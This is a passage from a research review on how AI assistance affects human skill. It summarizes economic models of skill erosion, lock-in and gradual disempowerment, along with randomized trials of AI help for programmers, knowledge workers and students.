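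Teachers could also penalize AI-written work when they detect it. If they caught half of it, the assistant with a skill of 0.8 would be as attractive as one with a skill of about 0.65. Such a penalty makes sense where the purpose of the task is to learn, but an employer who wants correct invoices has no reason to mark them down because AI produced them.

### Getting skill back

Under the equation for skill, a person in the low-skill state could practise again, but she stays there because she does every task worse by herself than she would with the assistant. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) compares this to the switching costs that keep customers with a supplier. Here the difficulty arises when people stop using AI, and it grows the longer they have used it. In that model, erosion affects whether people can return to working without AI, but not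 how readily they adopt it.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) distinguishes lock-in across a population from the skill gap that opens between individuals. In its model, people who work without AI become more skilled than those who use it. The gap is widest when people rarely switch between the two ways of working and stays small when they switch often.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026), which also pairs an equation for capability with one for delegation, describes the change beyond a critical threshold as irreversible. This is true only while people keep following the same delegation rule. In most of these models, skill can recover if someone requires practice or pays for it. At work, that person is usually the employer, who also tends to decide how much of the job goes to AI.

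### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, give the choice to a decision-maker who foresees the whole course of skill loss. A worker's output depends on her skill k and on how intensively she uses AI, which can again be called p:

output = (1 − p)k + p(a + bk − cp)

The number a is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and b is how much more it contributes when the user is skilled. The number c makes each additional bit of AI use less productive. If p stays constant, the worker's skill gradually approaches (1 − p) times her potential, where her potential is the skill she would reach without AI.

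An example with invented numbers shows why a well-informed person might still accept the loss. Let potential be 1, so that a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit a year without AI. Let a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0, and suppose she uses AI for half her work. Her output immediately rises to 1.35. As her skill then falls towards 0.5, her output falls towards 0.90, which is 10% below its level before she used AI. At one of the rates of skill change that Caosun and Aral use for illustration, her output takes five years to drop below 1.

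Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the decision-maker cares about later years. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, roughly a ten-year horizon, the early gains outweigh the later losses by about an eighth of a year's output. Caosun and Aral call this outcome "steady-state loss", because the worker ends up less productive than before even though adopting AI was rational. Warning such a decision-maker about deskilling would not change her decision, since she has already taken it into account.

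Caosun and Aral define the augmentation trap as a case where a manager decides how much AI a worker uses and the worker ends up worse off than if AI had never arrived. In the same example, a manager with a three-year horizon values the change at +0.41 years of output, while a worker with a twenty-year horizon values it at −0.71, so the worker is trapped if the manager decides. Caosun and Aral prove that a worker who sets her own AI use according to her own horizon cannot fall into the trap. In another of their examples, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would set it at 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's choice and 0.86 under her own.

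Losing skill usually hurts the worker, who is less skilled when she starts her next job. It can also hurt shareholders or later managers of the same firm. Workers may value skill for reasons that don't appear in the firm's accounts, such as side projects or the ability to change employers. Caosun and Aral write that a software engineer in a city with many employers will resist losing her coding ability, while one in a company town has less reason to object.

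Where the AI's contribution depends little on skill (b below 1), less skilled workers gain most from it and use it most. This can split a workforce permanently. In one example with a potential of 5, workers who start with skill below about 1.67 come to rely completely on AI and lose all their skill, while those above that level use little or no AI and reach their full potential. Huang and Vishnoi's model has a similar boundary, but the person in it drifts because she looks only at present results, whereas here the split follows from the best possible plan. A manager with a slightly shorter horizon can move a worker from one side to the other.

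In this model, an employer has reason to keep workers in practice if skilled workers get much better results from the AI, if practice would quickly restore lost skill, or if the workers will still be there years later. Employers can change some of these conditions. A law firm can have associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version, which makes the final product depend more on their judgement. It can also tie a manager's bonus to what the team can do without AI some years later. These measures lower output at first, so managers focused on short-term results will tend to avoid them.

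Caosun and Aral assume that using AI never builds skill, and that a and b stay constant. As AI improves, a should rise. Once full automation produces more than the worker could at her full potential, losing skill no longer reduces output, so in this model there is no steady-state loss to avoid. Huang and Vishnoi's result is limited in the same way when the assistant beats every expert.

### Keeping people in reserve

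In the model of Singh and colleagues, an employee takes over from a more skilled AI when it fails. A firm that plans for such failures sets a target level of skill, just high enough for its workers to take over, and gives each worker only the practice needed to reach it.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the target is 0.25 if the firm expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period, and 0.08 if it expects 30%. At 10% or below, the firm maintains no human skill, even though an AI that fails one time in ten is quite unreliable. These numbers are not estimates of any real workplace, and the target would be higher if failures were unusually costly.

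A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain. The share of work that must pass through a worker to keep her skill constant is:

e/(e + mf)

Here e is the rate of erosion, m the rate of learning and f the chance that the AI fails. With the same illustrative rates, the share is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. The share rises because workers in this model learn partly by handling failures, so they learn less when failures are rare. Other assumptions about learning can weaken this effect.

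In the model, if workers cannot move to another employer, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they gain the most from each hour of it and are cheaper to employ. Wages rise with skill, so a firm that lets skill decay also saves on pay. The managers Braverman described had a similar reason to simplify jobs. Workers who lose skill earn less later, and the firm also loses when the AI fails and nobody can do the job well.

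In Singh and colleagues' model, letting workers choose between two firms that pay the same wages changes who gets practice and why. The firms offer practice to attract recruits, since a job that builds skill leads to higher pay later. They give the most practice to workers just below the AI's level or a little lower, because those workers gain more in future wages and their involvement reduces output less. When workers can choose, a more capable AI increases the practice on offer, because in this model a wider gap between worker and AI leaves more to learn. A more reliable AI can increase or reduce it.

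An old objection to relying on this comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that firms will not pay for general training because trained workers can take their skills to a competitor. Singh and colleagues find that he is right when workers care little about the skill a job builds. In that case, workers' ability to change firms reduces practice below what a single firm would offer. When workers care a great deal, firms may compete by offering practice, or one may train workers while the other hires them away.

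All of this depends on the labour market continuing to pay for unaided skill. In the model, wages rise ever more steeply with that skill, even though the AI does the job better most of the time. If employers stopped paying for skill they seldom used, workers would gain nothing by choosing a firm that let them practise. Allowing practice would then no longer help firms recruit, and their only reason to allow it would be to have workers who can take over when the AI fails.

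### When the loss is shared

A firm that trains fewer people bears only part of the resulting loss, even if it plans carefully. Caosun and Aral note that apprenticeships and medical residencies need experienced people as teachers. If many firms let the same skill decay, the economy loses expertise that no single firm has a reason to preserve.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) have modelled this problem for a whole society. In their model, as summarized in Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* (2026), AI agents replace the effort by which people produce general knowledge. An economy can tip into a state where that knowledge vanishes, even though everyone still gets excellent personal advice. Someone who works through a problem and explains the answer also helps strangers who meet the same problem later. She has no incentive to count that benefit when she decides whether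 to ask an AI instead, so everyone can choose sensibly and still leave society with less knowledge. This harms later learners and anyone else who relies on shared knowledge, including people who never used AI.

Catrinescu offers the programming forum Stack Overflow as an example. New questions fell from more than 200,000 a month at the forum's peak in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots, as search engines and documentation improved, and then accelerated. People have nearly stopped adding to this public record of how to solve programming problems. That is not evidence that programmers know less, because knowledge may be accumulating elsewhere, for example in private conversations with AI systems.

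Catrinescu also extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become senior by practising on tasks that AI does not cover, and those tasks become fewer over time. In the baseline calculation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of seniors. The loss then reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The dates are not very reliable, because Catrinescu assumed the pace of AI adoption and had no measurement of how fast AI absorbs experts' knowledge. The delay is more informative, because it suggests that a firm can stop producing experts for years before its output falls.

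In this model, even a selfish employer has one reason to train juniors. No AI vendor can supply knowledge of the firm's own clients, old software and past decisions. A billing company might therefore make sure someone can explain why it rounds invoices the way it does, while letting general programming skill decay.

The shortage of juniors also affects oversight. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people learn to check difficult work by first doing a lot of routine work. When firms automate entry-level jobs, they reduce the future supply of people who can check AI, just as there is more AI output to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They expect firms to respond by using AI systems that nobody has properly checked, since the firm keeps the profit while others share the risk. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues, without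 a formal model, that today's experts direct AI well partly because they trained without it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all these models, someone still needs human skill, whether to produce output, cover failures or attract recruits. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens as that need disappears across society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, as long as firms and governments keep replacing people wherever it gives them an advantage. Those that hold back may lose out to rivals that don't.

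In Singh and colleagues' model, workers get practice because firms compete to hire them. Caosun and Aral likewise expect workers who can credibly threaten to leave to have more say over how their employer uses AI. Both protections assume that employers still want those workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers' bargaining power weakens as demand for human work falls, and people also lose influence over politics and culture. They might then find it hard to secure the rules that would protect their skills.

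By this argument, people could lose influence without losing any skill. The billing programmer could remain excellent at tracing faults and still lose influence if no company needed her to do it. Preserving skill would therefore not be enough to prevent disempowerment, but it could help, because people who understand a system can more easily notice when it stops working in their interest and run it differently.

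Kulveit and colleagues argue in words rather than equations. This lets them cover law, politics and culture together, which none of the equations above does, but it also means their argument gives no threshold or rate that a researcher could measure. One objection to their argument is that people already hold power without being useful to anyone. Pensioners vote, and shareholders who do no work can dismiss a company's directors. But these rights depend on institutions continuing to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would do so if they no longer needed people.

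## Randomized experiments with programmers and other workers

The models of skill and reliance assume that people who delegate more end up with less skill. Experimenters can test part of this assumption by randomly giving some people an assistant and then testing everyone without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with programmers learning a new tool.

### Learning a new library with a chat assistant

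All 52 participants knew Python, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, one of them a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

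The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unassisted group's score. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin do not explain the discrepancy.

Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the typical spread of scores within a group, was 0.738. The typical person with the assistant scored lower than about three-quarters of those without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred such trials (p = 0.01). The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because with 26 people in each group, a standard approximation puts the plausible range for d at about 0.2 to 1.3.

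The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, possibly because participants with the assistant had fewer errors to fix. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught ideas that came up in the quiz. If this explanation is right, the assistant removed the practice that programmers most need for checking an assistant's code.

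The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved significant time, but the unassisted group kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study.

The experiment covered one library, Trio, in one session of about an hour, so it cannot show whether the gap would last. Participants earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and did not need Trio afterwards. People learning a library for their job might have studied the assistant's code more closely.

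### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
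| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Generation, then comprehension | Took the assistant's code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked the assistant about concepts, requested explanations or asked follow-up questions about its code scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, which suggests thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

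The participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked only about concepts may have been better prepared from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The result is therefore weak evidence that the billing programmer can keep learning as long as she asks for explanations.

A larger trial shows that such comparisons can mislead. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues offered some adults an AI assistant for fraction problems and then took it away. Those who said they had not used it later solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in a control group that was never offered it. Hardly anyone in either group had used AI, so AI cannot explain the difference. The two groups had also done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, so people who turn down help evidently differ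 from others in ways that a short pretest does not detect.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar association in two controlled studies of problem solving. People who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better afterwards without it, but according to the paper, the study design cannot show that their involvement was the cause.

### When an agent writes the code

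Coding agents edit a user's files directly and can carry out a whole task from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expected these agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their experiment did, because users would have to think even less about what to ask.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

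The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but understood their own programs less well. The overall gap in comprehension was more than 0.80 standard deviations. On one type of question, students saw two equivalent pieces of code and had to pick the one in their own program. Agent users were right 59% of the time, little better than guessing, and chatbot users 96%. On questions about what a piece of code was for, agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86%.

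However, the groups scored almost the same (74% and 75%) when students had to predict what would happen if a given line changed, which is the type of question most like tracing a fault. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. People remember what they have typed, which may partly explain the very large gap in recognizing code.

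The students then had 20 minutes to add new features, such as a reset button, with help only from the snippet chatbot. The former agent users did about as well as the others, with an estimated advantage of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better). Balepur and colleagues think the agent users' better starting code offset their weaker understanding of it. Their statistical model supports this, but they did not randomize the quality of the starting code. Giving both groups the same working program to extend would be a cleaner test.

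The agent also hid differences in ability. Students who knew more about web programming built better games than their peers in the chatbot group, but not in the agent group, where nearly everyone scored well. In both groups, the students who knew more still understood their code better.

These results do not settle whether agents harm learning more than chat assistants. The effect sizes in the two programming experiments look similar, but Shen and Tamkin compared AI with no AI and tested knowledge of a new library, while Balepur and colleagues compared two AI tools and tested knowledge of the program just written. Answering the question directly would require one trial that compared no AI, a chat assistant and an agent, and gave everyone the same unaided test.

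### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran three trials with adults recruited online, each lasting about 15 minutes. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning, and these participants did the last three problems alone. The control group worked without AI throughout.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: after AI / no AI | Skipped: after AI / no AI | Effect on solving (d) |
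|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The first trial probably overstates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass that screen by copying answers. The screen therefore removed weaker participants from the control group but kept them in the AI group. The second trial screened everyone beforehand on problems they had to solve without AI. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

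Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in each trial, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest could come from less effort on the problems people attempted, or from less practice, since the control group had just worked through similar problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people could give up without losing money. Liu and colleagues argue that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, but they did not test this explanation directly.

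Although these adults could already do fractions, the result is weak evidence of deskilling, because people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes and the participants might have recovered by the next day.

### Trials that found no harm

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found no such drop. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem from several documents and reply to an email from their boss. Some, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone worked without AI to answer questions about the cause of the problem and the details of the case.

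Participants who had used AI did no worse on these questions than those who had not. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. Their advantage while AI was available had been 1.242 standard deviations, so most of it did not carry over. More educated participants who had used AI also did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

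Two differences from Liu and colleagues' trials might explain the contrast. Cruces and colleagues paid up to about 15 hours' minimum wage for good answers, so participants had reason to keep trying. The unaided questions also concerned the problem participants had just worked on, so someone who had read a good diagnosis from the assistant could repeat it without being any better at diagnosing the next company's problem. Cruces and colleagues say that their follow-up is not a general test of skill formation.

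Even when an assistant's benefit disappears completely, the person may have lost no skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who described AI as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science with the AI, but not once it was gone. They were back where they started, unlike a data scientist who loses an ability she once had.

Similarly, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions while it was available, with no detectable gain or loss in skill afterwards. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants who never asked for AI help improved between the first and last unaided phases. Those who did ask scored higher with AI than they later did alone, but a drop is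 expected when a capable assistant is removed and doesn't necessarily mean that their skills declined.

### Making people think before they delegate

Designers might encourage better use of AI by asking people to plan before the assistant writes anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried this with 297 US knowledge workers. Each wrote two briefs with the AI model GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working. For the first brief, half used an interface that asked about their message, reader and aim, then offered ways to break the task into parts. The others used an ordinary chat window. Everyone used the ordinary window for the second.

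The planning questions improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, but people who answered them took 28 minutes instead of 16. Their second brief was also better, by 0.21 standard deviations, and took no longer than the control group's. An AI model scored the briefs and agreed only moderately with human raters, but the human raters also found an advantage in both briefs.

In the second task, people who had answered the questions earlier gave the AI clearer goals and a better breakdown of the work. They had apparently learned to delegate better, which is useful for someone who will always have an assistant. This does not show that they became better writers, because AI was available for both briefs, so both scores measure assisted performance.

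Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues gave participants the only test without AI, asking them what their two briefs had been about. Among those who had answered the planning questions, 65% remembered the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. Only 159 people returned, and the estimates are very imprecise. Remembering a brief's topic is also very different from being able to write one. Because nobody worked without AI, the experiment cannot show whether planning questions prevent a loss of skill or merely make AI-assisted work more memorable.

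Users who were asked the questions rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and reported more mental effort. A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would probably remove the questions, even though they improved the work. Many users still did not plan on their own afterwards. For the second brief, 37% of those who had answered the questions pasted in the task's wording as a prompt, compared with 44% of the control group.

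People can learn more without trying harder. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They tried less hard during practice, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had practised with web search or feedback from human editors. This is evidence against Richardson and colleagues' view that people learn little from reading finished work. A good example may teach more when the learner can see what makes it good, as in a letter, than when the reasoning is hidden, as in a proof or a working program.

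How an AI explains its choice may also matter. Buçinca and colleagues (2025), cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, found that people who recommended exercises with an AI's help did better alone immediately afterwards if the AI had contrasted its choice with an alternative instead of only justifying it.

### Why experts are harder to test

Shen and Tamkin's trial is good evidence that an assistant can keep people from learning something new in a single session. Its participants included experienced programmers, but all were new to Trio, so their low scores show a failure to acquire a skill (never-skilling). None of these trials followed skilled people through months of delegation, so none tested whether it erodes skills they already have (deskilling).

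Researchers struggle to keep a comparison group from using AI, even in short trials. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The problem stopped only when the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Such monitoring is practical in an hour-long trial but not in a study that follows people at their jobs for a year.

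METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported that more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. People who refuse to join a study of deskilling might be those who depend on AI most, in which case the study could understate the loss of skill.

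A large employer can overcome some of these problems. For Bennett and colleagues' *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), an Indian IT company took away participating employees' usual AI tools for a day in August. The researchers had randomly assigned 6,806 people to work with no AI, a weaker AI model or a choice of models that included stronger ones, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants completed two programming sessions of three and a half hours each. But the main outcome is how well people worked under their assigned conditions, and those with AI kept it for both sessions. Switching it off for the second session would have tested, on a large sample, what happens immediately after people lose an assistant.

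Even that would cover only one day. An employer could study deskilling without banning AI by randomizing practice. The billing company could ask a randomly chosen half of its programmers to trace faults by hand one day a week, and let the rest delegate as usual. Testing both groups without AI at the start and after a year would show how much difference the weekly practice made.

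## Trials of AI help in teaching

Schools are convenient for measuring unaided performance because they already set practice work and then examine students without help. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues used this routine to test two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the trial in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

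### A chatbot that gave answers and a tutor that withheld them

About fifty mathematics classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions each, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam both counted towards students' grades. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period.

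The control group practised with course notes and a textbook. A second group had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to follow the student's requests and help her solve the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had much longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students commonly make and advice on how to respond to them.

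In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get a full solution. GPT Tutor would ask what she had tried and, if she had not started, what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she stayed stuck, it could give her the next step, but never the whole solution.

Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages gives these scores out of 100:

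| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 points (17%) below the control group. Given the standard error, the loss was plausibly between about 1 and 10 points. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, and a loss of more than 3 points or a gain of more than 2 is unlikely.

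Practice scores would have misled a school choosing between these tools and the textbook. Students using either tool scored higher in practice than those using the textbook, but on the exam the GPT Base group did worse than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor's 36-point lead had disappeared. The students' own opinions would have misled the school too. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

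GPT Base could have harmed students by misleading them or by doing their practice for them. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it reasoned incorrectly, but the researchers found no evidence of that. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. The researchers conclude that students were copying its answers. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", which supports this conclusion.

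This evidence is indirect. In the same analysis, the estimated loss was 3.5 points on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base always solved correctly, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, because it withheld solutions and had correct ones to work from. A version that had the correct solutions but gave them to students who asked would have shown which difference mattered.

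Students also found it hard to get around GPT Tutor in the classroom, because a teacher and a member of staff watched to make sure they opened no other website. At home, a student who wanted the answer could have pasted the problem into an ordinary chatbot. Students can get around the study modes now in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the same way.

### Trials in which AI tutoring raised learning

Kestin, Miller and colleagues got a better result with a tutor of similar design in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Over two weeks, 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard had one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class. Liang reports in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and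 in less time.

According to The Hechinger Report, the tutor was instructed to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. It was compared with a strong form of teaching, in which students solved problems with their peers while the lecturer gave feedback. Miller told the Harvard Gazette, in *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), that the course was already "very, very well taught". KQED reports that the tutor used the same activities as the class and the feedback notes that Kestin had planned to deliver there.

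No group worked through those materials at home without AI. Students at home could spend as long as they liked on each step, whereas a lecturer has to move the whole room on. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from working at their own pace with well-prepared notes, and written hints might have provided that benefit too. The tests came soon after the lessons, so the trial did not measure how much students remembered by the end of term. Kestin and colleagues recommend using the tutor for students' first substantial introduction to difficult material, which would free class time for more advanced problem solving.

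An assistant can also advise the teacher instead of the student. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) worked with a company whose human tutors teach mathematics by text chat. When a child made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or choose a different teaching strategy. A language model wrote the suggestions, using instructions based on experienced teachers' descriptions of how they respond to mistakes.

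The trial randomly assigned tutors to have the tool or not. It covered 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, and 783 of the tutors taught during its seven weeks. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. With lower-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise. Pupils' scores on end-of-year tests did not improve significantly, but the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement because most pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool.

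Pupils still have to solve the problems themselves, but the tool does part of the tutors' job. Wang and colleagues write that it builds tutors' skills. However, they did not test tutors after taking it away, and they list this as future work. The lower-rated tutors may have learned to ask better questions, or they may only have passed on the model's questions. Either way, they had plenty of practice without the tool, because tutors used it only about once per session.

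Giving AI to teachers does not always improve their teaching. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft study reported by FutureEd, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a private school chain in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who co-wrote the study and also worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, suspects that teachers had AI produce homework and lesson plans and added little of their own, and that the material was worse as a result.

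### Learning a new topic with an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot, although the other results so far might suggest that AI helps students only when it is designed to teach. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool, and two-thirds of those did. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. A week later they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, again without help.

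On the first test, which had five questions, the control group answered 56.3% correctly and students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a gain of about a third of a question. On a ten-question test a week later, the control group answered 49.5% correctly and the students who had been allowed AI scored 5.1 points higher, or about half a question. Both differences would be unusual by chance (p = 0.034 and 0.027). The second essays of students who had been allowed AI also scored about 0.4 points out of 10 higher for both writing and relevance, though the difference in overall quality could be due to chance.

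Students allowed to use AI broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the gain on that test, but it does not readily explain a lead that lasted a week.

A more likely explanation is that students used their time differently. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. They most often asked the AI to explain a concept.

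Contractor and Reyes also read the chat records and compared students who used AI to support their own work with those who had it do the work for them. The second group's essays were better by 0.54 standard deviations while they had AI, but this advantage was gone a week later. On the later knowledge test the two groups were closer, at 0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations above the control group, and neither difference from the control group was statistically significant. The students chose how to use AI, so the comparison has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's six patterns of use.

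Students in the bottom quarter by college grades or admissions-test scores benefited least, gaining about 0.05 standard deviations on the first test. Access to a chatbot may therefore widen gaps between students.

Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that AI will raise learning in general. Students in the laboratory had little else to do with any time they saved, while students with an essay due can finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes cite Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who found that AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who had finished their homework unusually fast and scored highly on it.

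### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in who did the work, what the comparison group did and when the test came.

| Trial | Who did the work that the test measured | Comparison group | When the test came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Often the chatbot | Same problems with a textbook | Same session | Loss |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | The student, with hints | Same problems with a textbook | Same session | No reliable difference |
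| Kestin and colleagues | The student, with step-by-step help | A well-taught class | Soon after the lesson | Gain |
| Wang and colleagues | The pupil, with a human tutor | Human tutors without the tool | End of the lesson | Small gain |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly the student | Same task without AI | At once and a week later | Gain both times |

Whether the student or the AI produces the answer best explains the gap between the two Turkish tutors. This also fits the Middlebury result if we consider which part of the work students handed over. GPT Base solved equations for students who were about to be tested on solving equations. At Middlebury, AI did some of the drafting, but the multiple-choice tests measured knowledge of the topic. A student could leave some of the writing to AI and use the time to read about gene editing.

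Their comparison groups help explain why GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor had such different results despite their similar designs. Every student in the Turkish trial had already had a lesson from a teacher, so GPT Tutor could improve only the practice that followed, whereas the Harvard tutor replaced the lesson.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people who practised mathematics. Those given hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those given no help improved by 1.85%. ChatGPT's hints had no statistically significant advantage over hints written by human tutors. How effective the AI's help appears therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with.

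The timing of the test explains less, because both losses and gains appear on immediate tests, but it affects how much the results show about lasting skill. The loss from GPT Base might have grown over the following weeks, as research on desirable difficulties would predict, or disappeared once students revised for a final exam. Contractor and Reyes know of only two other experiments that measured retention. One tested cover-letter writing after a day, the other tested changes to code after a week, and both found a benefit of 0.41 standard deviations.

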